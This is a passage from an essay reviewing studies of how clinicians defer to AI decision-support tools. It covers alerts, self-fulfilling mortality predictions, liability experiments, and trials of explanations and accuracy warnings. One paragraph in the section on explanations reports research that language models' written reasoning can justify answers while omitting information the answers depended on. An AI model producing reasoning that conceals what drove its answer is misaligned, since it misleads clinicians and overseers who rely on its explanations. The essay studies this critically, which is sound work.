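A prompt can start a moral conversation without settling how it should end. Mrs Pruitt's oncologist might read the message, remember the wedding, and ask only whether Mrs Pruitt would like to talk about the months ahead. The Indiana questions allowed this kind of judgement. Doctors were asked for their own view of the risk, and those who answered "no" to the last question did not have to do anything else.

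Other designs put more pressure on the doctor. Mahendraker and colleagues describe an earlier pilot by Courtright and colleagues in which the software triggered palliative care consultations automatically. Of these, 42.5% were declined on the grounds that the patient had no palliative care needs. That left more than half, compared with the 21% of patients for whom the Indiana doctors planned a conversation or consultation. The patients and hospitals differed, but one would expect a gap in this direction when a busy doctor has to act to stop a consultation rather than to start one.

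The way a hospital measures success can also push doctors towards one outcome. In Indiana, nine patients in the alert group left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with three in the other group. More also entered hospice, which provides comfort care at the end of life, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers still describe the differences as possible signs of choices that patients and families preferred, though they acknowledge that they had trouble measuring whether care matched patients' goals.

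A patient who hears her prognosis and asks for every available treatment has had just as good a conversation as one who chooses hospice. If a hospital counts only the choice of hospice as a success, its doctors will learn that it prefers that choice. They may then present the options in a way that makes patients more likely to choose hospice, even if nobody has told them to.

### Patients whose risk rises late

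An alert can also lead doctors to overlook patients it does not flag. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (Parikh, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined how an algorithm's predictions changed over the last six months of life for 3,280 patients at a Pennsylvania health system. Each week, the algorithm had used 559 items from the medical record to predict the risk of death within 180 days for every patient with an upcoming appointment.

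For 63.9% of the patients, the predicted risk started fairly high and rose steadily. For the other 36.1%, it typically stayed low until about 30 days before death and then rose sharply. An alert based on a high score would have reached these patients' doctors very late, perhaps only after the patient was too ill for a proper conversation.

Patients in the first group had 1.87 times the odds of enrolling in hospice (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 2.37) after adjusting for other differences. They were also less likely to die in hospital or to enter intensive care in their last month. The algorithm may not have caused these differences, because doctors may also have found the deaths in the second group harder to foresee.

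The danger is that a doctor will treat a low score as a reason to wait. She might otherwise raise the subject with anyone who has advanced cancer, but with the software she may start to think the conversation is only for patients with a message beside their names. Leaving out the others for that reason would be an omission error. The researchers suggest that some patients would do better with palliative care soon after diagnosis, whether or not an algorithm flags them.

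That would reach more of the patients who die unexpectedly, but it would also mean conversations with many who will live for years. The study cannot show how many, because it included only people who had died. Most patients with low scores presumably went on living, so a sudden death after a low score does not necessarily mean the software missed a warning.

### Predictions that make themselves true

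A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps cause the predicted outcome. This is a particular risk with life support. If doctors withdraw a ventilator because software predicts death, the patient will usually die, and the prediction will appear correct in the record.

Suppose software gives each of 100 patients on ventilators a 90% risk of death, but only 60 would die if doctors continued treatment for all of them. The doctors trust the software and withdraw life support from 80 patients, all of whom die. Of the 20 who continue treatment, 12 die, which is the true rate of 60%. In total, 92 of the 100 patients die.

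In general, if doctors withdraw treatment from a share *w* of patients, and a share *m* would die with continued treatment, then

observed death rate = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

In the example, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%. A researcher who compared the predicted 90% with the observed 92% would conclude that the software was very accurate. But 32 of the 80 patients whose treatment stopped (40%) would have survived if it had continued. The researcher could not tell from the records that any of them would have survived, or which ones.

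The error can then grow if developers retrain the software on these records, because it will then estimate that 92% of such patients die. Doctors may become more confident in it and withdraw treatment from 90 of the next 100, which raises the death rate to 96%. This can happen without anyone acting carelessly, since each doctor can point to the tool's excellent record.

Only 60% of the 20 patients who continued treatment died. This may not count against the software, because doctors tend to continue treatment for patients who seem to have the best chance, so the 20 may have been less ill. A better check is to run the software without showing doctors its predictions, in a hospital that seldom withdraws treatment early. Even there, some patients will die after a decision to stop treatment.

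Other predictions can lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may count a useful warning as a false alarm. A tool can therefore look better or worse than it is, depending on what doctors do with its advice.

The problem is subtler for goals-of-care alerts. Suppose Mrs Pruitt would live seven months with the second course of chemotherapy and five without it. If the alert leads to a conversation in which she decides against chemotherapy, she will die within the six months the prediction covers. The alert will have helped make its prediction come true, but she may have made the choice she wanted. It would be different if her oncologist had treated the 45% as a verdict and steered her away from chemotherapy, but the record would show the same prediction, conversation and date of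 death in both cases.

### What usage and override records can show

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a tool by dismissing its alert or declining its recommendation. If clinicians rarely override the tool, they might be following it without thinking, or it might usually be right. A very high override rate might mean that they consider each alert and find it unhelpful, or that they have stopped reading alerts.

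Doctors in the Indiana pilot agreed with the model about every patient, but they evidently had views of their own. They rated the risk as mild for 17 of the 42 patients, moderate for 17 and high for only eight. Patients they rated as high risk died much more often than those they rated as mild. A count of agreements alone would have missed these distinctions and suggested complete deference.

Agreeing that a patient might die also didn't commit a doctor to planning a conversation. A doctor who planned none may have had a good reason, such as a relative arriving the next day, or may have been busy or found the subject unpleasant. About three quarters of the 84 patients in the two groups survived their stay and the month after discharge, so not planning a conversation wasn't always a mistake.

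Records can sometimes show whether an alert influences doctors. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a patient's risk of death reaches 40%. Patients at 39% and 41% are almost equally ill, but only the doctors of those at 41% get the alert. If 10% of patients just below the threshold have a goals-of-care conversation and 30% of those just above it do, the alert is probably responsible for the extra 20 percentage points. But the figures would not show whether those doctors had weighed the alert or just cleared it.

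Detailed records of how doctors respond to alerts provide a little more evidence of their ethical reasoning. A doctor who dismisses an alert within a second probably didn't read it, but one who takes two minutes may have been thinking about the patient or answering the phone. Some systems prompt doctors for a reason, but a doctor in a hurry can pick the first one on the list. A note that mentions a patient's request to wait until after a wedding is better evidence, though doctors may consider such requests without recording them.

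These records are therefore a poor way to detect a loss of moral skill, and none of the colonoscopy or alert studies tried to measure one. The Norwegian design could be adapted to test for part of such a loss. Researchers could count the goals-of-care conversations that doctors start before a hospital introduces alerts, while it uses them, and after it turns them off. If doctors started fewer conversations after the alerts than before them, they might have become worse at noticing for themselves when one was due. To learn whether they had also become worse at weighing what a patient wants, researchers would have to listen to the conversations or ask the doctors for their reasons.

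## What clinicians say, and the pull of liability and reputation

Hospital records rarely include a clinician's reasons for following or dismissing a tool's advice, so researchers have also interviewed and surveyed clinicians. Most of the doctors they interviewed want to keep the final decision. But doctors can have reasons to follow a tool that have little to do with whether it is right, such as how a court would view a doctor who ignored it.

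### What doctors mean by final responsibility

For *Many roads lead to Rome* (2022), Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, which was preparing to introduce a records system with built-in decision support. The physicians had little experience of such software. They sorted 30 descriptions of what it might do, mostly with drug orders and diagnostic tests, and explained their thinking as they went.

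The physicians mainly reasoned about who should do what. They assumed that each task belonged either to doctors or to software, and judged each feature by whether it respected that division. They were happy to hand over administrative work but resisted handing over diagnosis and treatment. Where they drew the line depended partly on their own jobs. One surgeon expected software to take over both diagnosis and the choice of therapy, but thought surgery could not be automated.

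The physicians almost never mentioned justice, beneficence or patient autonomy, and when they defended autonomy, they usually meant their own. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues note that the physicians' arguments may still have reflected ethical beliefs. Drug alerts and test orders also gave them little reason to discuss competing values, so the fact that they rarely mentioned these principles doesn't show that they would overlook a conflict like Mrs Pruitt's.

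Almost all of them wanted doctors to keep "final responsibility", which in practice meant feeling in charge, having a general idea of what the software was suggesting, and being able to overrule it. Feeling in charge mattered more to them than how much control they actually had. Several even preferred software that would let them overrule a suggestion only if they gave a reason.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the physicians were asking for a very limited form of control. They contrast it with a stricter account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who argue that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons and somebody who designs or uses it understands its moral effects. A physician could have all the control the Ghent physicians wanted and still not know why her hospital's alert threshold was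 40%.

However, requiring a doctor to give a reason when she overrules a suggestion may make her responsibility more meaningful, because she has to think about why she disagrees. The drawback is that a busy doctor has an incentive to follow the suggestion if following it takes one click and overruling it takes a written sentence. Software could ask for a reason in both cases, though that would take more of her time. Some of the physicians already feared that software would encourage laziness.

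### Antibiotic dilemmas in Singapore

Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, asked doctors directly about moral conflicts. Between October 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 30 at a large public hospital in Singapore about a fictional surgeon, Max, whose hospital uses AI to recommend antibiotics. Twenty had no prior knowledge of such tools.

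In one scenario, a tourist from South India develops an infection after bowel surgery. The software was trained on data from the hospital's past patients, so it might miss bacteria that are common in India but rare in Singapore. Ten doctors apparently raised this problem themselves, fourteen saw it only after the interviewer asked where the data came from, and six never addressed it. The doctors who needed a prompt could explain why a patient's origin mattered once they thought about it, but they had not connected this with how developers build such a tool. One doctor was content to trust software designed by the hospital's infectious disease specialists.

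The doctors were more independent when the software recommended a narrow-spectrum antibiotic. A broad-spectrum drug kills more kinds of bacteria, so it is safer for a patient with an unidentified infection, but it also encourages resistance that can harm future patients. Fifteen doctors would have prescribed the broad-spectrum drug and ten would have followed the software. Max's hospital had introduced the software to tackle resistance, so the advice may have favoured future patients over the current one. But the reasons the doctors gave were mostly about unreliable data and the danger of missing an infection. They may not have noticed that the advice they rejected could contain a value judgement.

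In another scenario, the patient refuses the recommended antibiotic because she fears side effects. Only ten doctors suggested looking for an alternative, and many of the others would have tried to persuade her. Huang and colleagues interpret this as putting beneficence before autonomy, and worry that doctors will press patients harder when software has labelled a treatment the best. They may be right, but persuasion can respect autonomy, and one doctor they quote wanted to first find out what the patient was afraid of. The study also did not include a version where a person made the recommendation, so it cannot show that software made the doctors more insistent.

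### How much a clinician should understand

Funer et al. (2024) interviewed 15 German medical students in their fourth or fifth year about two hypothetical tools. One guided a surgeon's cuts, and the other forecast the course of a patient's kidney disease and helped plan treatment. All the students wanted scientific proof that a tool helped patients, but they disagreed about what else a doctor needs.

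Funer et al. describe two views among students. "The one relying" thinks doctors should use whatever causes the least harm on average and need not know how it works. On this view, a doctor is not to blame for harm to a patient if the evidence supported using the tool and she had explained the risks. "The one controlling" thinks a doctor must check each output against the individual patient, and is at fault if she misses an error because she relied on the tool too much. She therefore needs to know what data the tool learned from and how it reached its recommendation. Two students clearly held the relying view, six clearly held the controlling view, and the rest were in between. The sample is too small to show how common either view is.

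Checking each output can make care worse, even though it sounds more responsible. Suppose a tool is right for 90 of 100 patients and a doctor overrules it 12 times. Her patients get 88 correct decisions if she is right in five of those cases and wrong in seven, and 92 if she is right in seven and wrong in five. Understanding the tool helps her patients if it helps her overrule it in the right cases.

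The two views differ less on moral advice, because there is no agreed way to prove that patients do better with it. A student who held the relying view could trust a well-tested estimate of 45%, but by her own standard she would not yet have grounds to rely on the recommendation that came with it.

### Worry about lost skills

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The survey defined deskilling as overreliance on AI that reduces people's skills and their ability to spot errors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States for the report between 11 and 14 March 2026. They were asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", but the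 report does not list the possible answers, so the figures may include people who were only somewhat concerned.

Lenharo describes these clinicians as worried about "losing their skills", but the question did not specify whose skills. Patients were almost as concerned (68%), presumably about clinicians' skills.

The American Medical Association asked physicians to rate their concern about different groups on a five-point scale. One of the top two levels was chosen by 70% for medical students and residents, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. It makes sense to worry most about trainees, who may never acquire the skills. The gap between colleagues and oneself is harder to justify, because each of these physicians is somebody else's colleague. As a group, they probably worry either too little about themselves or too much about one another.

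Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in these worries, because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that its report names as a trusted source for checking AI answers. Neither survey asked specifically about moral judgement.

### What self-report cannot show

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were also somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verify its output. The experiments with wrong advice give some reason to doubt that confidence, since physicians using CORA sometimes gave up right answers even though they could see its citations. But these were different clinicians using a particular tool, so their mistakes do not prove that anyone in the survey was overconfident.

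People may also be unaware of what influences them. In the experiments with an invented disease, physicians' stated trust in AI did not detectably predict how closely they followed its labels. An intensive care doctor who rejected a dangerous dose recommended by the system but adjusted her own prescription towards it might sincerely tell an interviewer that she had ignored the advice.

Doctors may be unwilling to tell an interviewer about other influences, such as following a recommendation mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Most of the interviews were also about imaginary software, so they are better evidence of what doctors value than of what they would do on a busy ward. Experiments avoid some of these problems by varying one thing at random. Researchers have run such experiments on liability and reputation with the people who judge doctors, but not yet with doctors making the decisions.

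### How jurors and physicians judge a doctor who follows AI

A malpractice case often depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. In 2019, Price and colleagues argued that this could discourage doctors from following AI when it recommends unusual treatment, because the law tends to favour standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with US adults eligible for jury service. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

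Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer whose dose of chemotherapy harmed her. The AI system that doctors at her hospital routinely used had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one. Her doctor had either accepted this advice or rejected it and given the other dose.

Participants then imagined that Ella had sued. Physicians imagined they were a medical expert in the case, and everyone else imagined they were a juror. All of them rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings.

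| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

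When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated rejecting the advice 0.5 to 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting about equally reasonable. Tobia and colleagues had found the same pattern. This counts against the fear that the law will deter doctors from following unusual AI advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice statistically equivalent, but their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the German physicians, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.12 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.67 in favour of accepting it, so accepting could still have a noticeable advantage.

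Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI's support more directly. US adults rated the nonstandard dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when it had recommended the standard dose (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.71). They also rated the standard dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it (0.16 to 0.67). German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it (0.17 to 1.34). An American doctor therefore seems to gain some protection by agreeing with the AI, whichever dose she gives.

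The protection is modest and may not carry over to real trials. Every version received an average rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards judging even the least popular decision reasonable. They did not deliver a verdict or hear opposing experts. The experiment used one case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants for leaving the survey unfinished or failing attention checks. The German physicians came from academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

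### The cost of being seen to use AI

Doctors may also worry about their colleagues' opinions, which pull the other way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins health system to rate a fictional physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The clinicians were mostly physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One group read a version that did not mention AI. A second group read that the physician used generative AI as the main tool for reaching the decision, and a third read that the physician used it only to verify the decision.

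On a seven-point scale, participants rated the physician's clinical skill at an average of 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify the decision and 3.79 when it was the main tool. Their ratings of overall competence were almost identical to those for clinical skill. They also expected patients to have a worse experience with a physician who used AI. Yet they rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, at 4.30 out of 7, or 4.96 if an institution had customised it.

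The experiment did not include a physician who looked up a guideline or asked a colleague, so some of the penalty may be for needing help of any kind. The researchers invited about 4,000 clinicians, and the few who completed the survey may have had unusually strong views. The survey dates from August and September 2024, and clinicians have adopted language models quickly since then, so the penalty may have shrunk as using them became normal.

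A doctor's concern for her reputation discourages her from consulting AI or admitting that she did. Once the advice is in the record, though, fear of liability encourages her to agree with it. Mrs Pruitt's oncologist gets the hospital's message whether or not she wants it, so colleagues have little reason to think less of her for receiving it, but they can see whether she dismissed it. If she asked a chatbot on her own phone, she could avoid both risks by telling nobody, but then her colleagues could not question the advice and Mrs Pruitt could not ask about it.

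### Trust and self-protection

In defensive deference, a doctor follows a tool's advice even though she thinks it is slightly worse for the patient, because following it would be easier to defend. A doctor who follows a tool because she trusts it, by contrast, believes it is probably right. Defensive deference also differs from unexamined deference because the doctor has weighed the recommendation, but she has considered her own protection as well as the patient's good.

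The incentive depends on how likely each choice is to cause harm, as well as on how a court would treat her if it did:

chance of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor thinks her own plan has a 10% chance of harming the patient and the tool's plan has a 12% chance. She also thinks that, if the patient is harmed, her chance of being held liable is 30% if she rejected the tool's advice and 20% if she followed it. Her overall risk of liability is then 3% with her own plan and 2.4% with the tool's. She is legally safer following the tool, although its plan would harm two more patients in every 100. If the tool's plan had a 20% chance of causing harm, her risk of liability from following it would rise to 4%, and her own plan would be safer for both her and the patient. Deferring to the tool to avoid liability is therefore most tempting when its advice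 seems only slightly wrong, as it often will when a moral choice is finely balanced.

These figures are invented, and the liability experiments measured ratings of reasonableness rather than chances of losing a case. A doctor's behaviour also depends on what she believes a court would do, which may differ from what jurors think. In Singapore, 22 of the 30 doctors thought Max should be liable if he followed the AI's advice and his patient got worse. Huang and colleagues expect this belief to make doctors cautious about accepting AI's advice. But they did not ask what would happen if Max rejected good advice, and a doctor who expects blame either way may still think it safer to agree with the AI. The American Medical Association found that physicians ranked clear liability rules as the regulatory step most likely to increase their trust in and use of AI. This shows that physicians care about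 liability, but not whether it makes them more or less likely to follow AI's advice.

Mrs Pruitt's oncologist might feel more pressure from the hospital than from a court. If she waits and Mrs Pruitt dies before the wedding, a reviewer will find a dismissed alert and no record of a conversation. The record will look fine if she talks to Mrs Pruitt today, even if that ruins her patient's last good weeks. She could have the conversation for that reason alone, even though she still thinks it would be kinder to wait.

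Trust and self-protection call for different remedies. Learning where a tool fails may help a doctor who trusts it too much, but would do little for one who already thinks the advice is wrong and is afraid to depart from it. She needs to know that her hospital and its insurer will accept "the patient asked to wait until after the wedding" as a good reason, an assurance that would not help a colleague who never noticed a problem with the advice.

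To test whether doctors follow a tool's advice to protect themselves, researchers could ask them privately which option is best for a patient, then show them contrary advice from the tool and ask for a decision. They would tell a random half of the doctors that a reviewer might later see both the advice and their response. If those doctors followed the advice more often than the rest but still privately preferred their own option, self-protection would be the likely reason.

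## Trials of explanations, warnings and prompts to reflect

Most remedies that researchers have tested could help a clinician who trusts a tool too much, but not one who follows it to protect herself. Some give the clinician an explanation of why the tool produced its output. Others warn her when the output may be wrong, or make her think before accepting it.

### What an explanation shows

A risk score may come with feature weights, which show which facts about the patient raised or lowered the score most. Image-analysis software may colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected its output, and a language model can write out its reasoning.

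Explanations can reveal mistakes that the output alone would not reveal. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining how the model worked showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor, presumably because people call a priest when they already expect a death. If a hospital changed how it arranged these visits, the predictions could become wrong even though patients were just as ill as before.

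But feature weights simplify what a model does, which can mislead clinicians. Suppose the software gives Mrs Pruitt a 45% risk because she has both an infection and a low level of protein in her blood. With only one of these, or neither, it would give her 15%. A common method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much each fact raises the score when it is added first and when it is added second. The infection adds nothing if it comes first and 30 points if it comes second, so it gets 15 points, and so does the low protein. These weights are correct by the method's own rule, but they don't show how the score would change if the infection cleared. An oncologist who knows that it has cleared might subtract its 15 points and settle on 30%, but the software would now give 15%.

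A coloured patch on an X-ray leaves out even more, because it shows a doctor where to look but not which features there counted as a sign of pneumonia.

Written reasoning seems more complete, but it may not describe what produced the answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' reasoning justified answers without mentioning information those answers had depended on. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps a model writes before its answer help to shape that answer. But those steps may omit other influences, and users often see only a summary of them written by a smaller model. A justification that the doctor asks for after the answer cannot have influenced it.

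### Explanations of predictions and doses

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

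Clinicians who had a standard model with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of research on overreliance, suggests why explanations can fail to reduce it. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. To check a highlighted X-ray, a doctor has to read the X-ray, which is the task the software was supposed to help with.

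Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured influence rather than accuracy. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis. For some patients, they saw only the case. For others, they also saw other doctors' prescriptions, an AI system's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the features that had mattered most.

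Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the case. When the AI also gave an explanation, the difference was 85 ml. Both figures count differences in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors accounts for part of them. Doctors took about as long per case with the explanation (83 seconds) as with the suggestion alone (79 seconds). They may have barely used the explanation, and some told the researchers that the features it listed made no physiological sense.

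The researchers also asked the doctors how useful the explanations were. The doctors' answers did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't rely on doctors' opinions to judge whether an explanation works.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' later *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) looked more closely at the 19 doctors whose eye movements researchers recorded in the mock intensive care ward. The AI screen showed each recommendation with four explanations: similar past cases, a comparison of the expected results of different doses, predicted mortality, and feature weights. If explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice, doctors would presumably study them more when the advice is dangerous.

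The doctors looked at the screen 258 more times per case when the advice was unsafe. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the extra looks almost entirely to the recommendation itself. This seems a little strong, since the four explanations together apparently received 76 of them. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The doctors may also not have needed an explanation to recognise an extreme overdose.

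### When a model displays its reasoning

The best evidence for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

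| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points | Radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

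Spitzer and colleagues conclude that displaying a model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did this better than those who saw the list, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They were more accurate than that last group because they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often and because GPT-4 gave them one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases, since the request for reasoning changed its answers. That one case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the two groups, if about 90% of radiologists followed the correct diagnosis and none would have got it right otherwise.

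Two further analyses gave conflicting results. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step group still did best. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, showing its reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second analysis leaves out cases where the format made a larger difference. The trial is good evidence that a model's output format matters, but it doesn't establish that radiologists used the reasoning to catch mistakes.

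The result for the list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete to doctors, so they stop thinking of others. This somewhat supports the worry that a list of moral considerations would have the same effect.

Lack and colleagues are much more sceptical of displayed reasoning. They argue that it resembles a human expert's thinking, so users may treat the model as an authority, especially if they already believe machines are more objective than people. The model's output then replaces a doctor's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. They cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another study, even random citations made people trust an answer more.

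They conclude that AI training should warn people against asking models for reasons. This goes too far, because without reasons Mrs Pruitt's oncologist could not discover that a model had not accounted for the wedding. The danger they describe is real, but they mostly argue how deference might arise and ran no experiment to measure how often it does.

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians are less vulnerable than lay people. Lack and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice about skin disease better than lay people. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, quotes Xu saying that a language model's explanations produced "particularly strong deference" even among physicians when the explanations came first. Both could be true, since physicians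 may resist wrong advice better than lay people and still defer more when they read the explanation before forming a view.

### Explaining a moral recommendation

Suppose software ranks three treatments for a cancer patient by expected survival and puts a second course of chemotherapy first. An explanation might list the patient's age, kidney function and tumour size. The oncologist could check these facts, but the list would not explain why the software ranked treatments by survival instead of comfort. Somebody chose that criterion beforehand, and the explanation covers only how the software applied it.

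The same is true of the hospital's message. Feature weights can explain the 45%, but not the 40% threshold, which the hospital chose. They also might not have exposed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The main reason given for a score might be "two hospital stays last year" whether the score predicts cost or illness, so a doctor could read an accurate explanation and still not know which one it predicts. She would need value disclosure, which is information about what a tool favours when values conflict.

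Explanations can still help with some moral questions. If an explanation shows that a tool gave a patient's age a large weight in a recommendation about life support, a doctor who thinks that unfair can object. She can also find something in the tool's written reasoning that she had not considered.

She may not weigh that reasoning, though. In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, members of the public followed moral advice about equally often whether or not it came with an argument. The finding that explanations help only when checking is easy also suggests they will help less with moral advice. A doctor can check a claim about kidney function against a blood test. But to check whether Mrs Pruitt's wish to wait should outweigh the benefit of telling her now, the doctor has to weigh the two herself, which is the work the advice was supposed to save.

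### Warnings about accuracy

A warning can show a doctor when to check a recommendation without identifying the error. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

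The trial's comparison group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

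The result is promising, although the interval includes gains too small to matter much. In the team's earlier trial, errors in three of six cases had lowered scores by about 14 points. The cues may therefore have reversed roughly half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed to the gain or the traffic light produced all of it.

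The gain could have come from physicians reconsidering the case when they saw a red light, or from physicians simply trusting the light instead of the recommendation. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the light turns red for 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. A doctor who works through every red case herself and accepts every green one will think about 23 patients and defer on 77. She will accept 5 wrong recommendations, compared with 20 if she accepted everything, but she will defer more often than a doctor who checks every case.

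To find out which is happening, researchers would need to look at cases where the cue is wrong. If physicians accept the same bad advice more often with a green light than with no light, they are deferring partly to the cue.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is roughly parallel, with citations as the cue. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its citations found at least one supportive, and on 65.8% when they did not. Supportive citations were therefore sensible to rely on, but the more reliable a cue generally is, the less reason a doctor has to look past it when it fails. When physicians found support for a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one.

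Another kind of warning replaces doubtful advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. For conditions where the model was likely to mislead them, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. In a third comparison, the software withheld these predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

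Hiding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to treat patients who needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming they understood that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was well, but some may still have found it reassuring. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the software performed better than a real system could.

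Software that declined to give moral advice might have a similar effect. The message about Mrs Pruitt could give her risk and leave her oncologist to decide whether to talk with her. An oncologist used to receiving recommendations might then conclude that no conversation is due, even though this approach would seem to respect the oncologist's judgement.

A traffic light is even harder to apply to a moral choice. The three models in the trial by Qazi and colleagues assessed whether a diagnosis was accurate, but there is no accuracy to assess in advice such as "wait until after the wedding". If other models rated that advice, a green light would show only that their ratings reflected the same priorities as the advice. In the audit by Chandak and colleagues, all 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, so a panel of models could easily approve advice that many doctors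 would reject. A light that turned amber when experienced doctors disagree about similar cases would at least show the oncologist clearly that the question is open, though she would still have to answer it.

### Making clinicians think first

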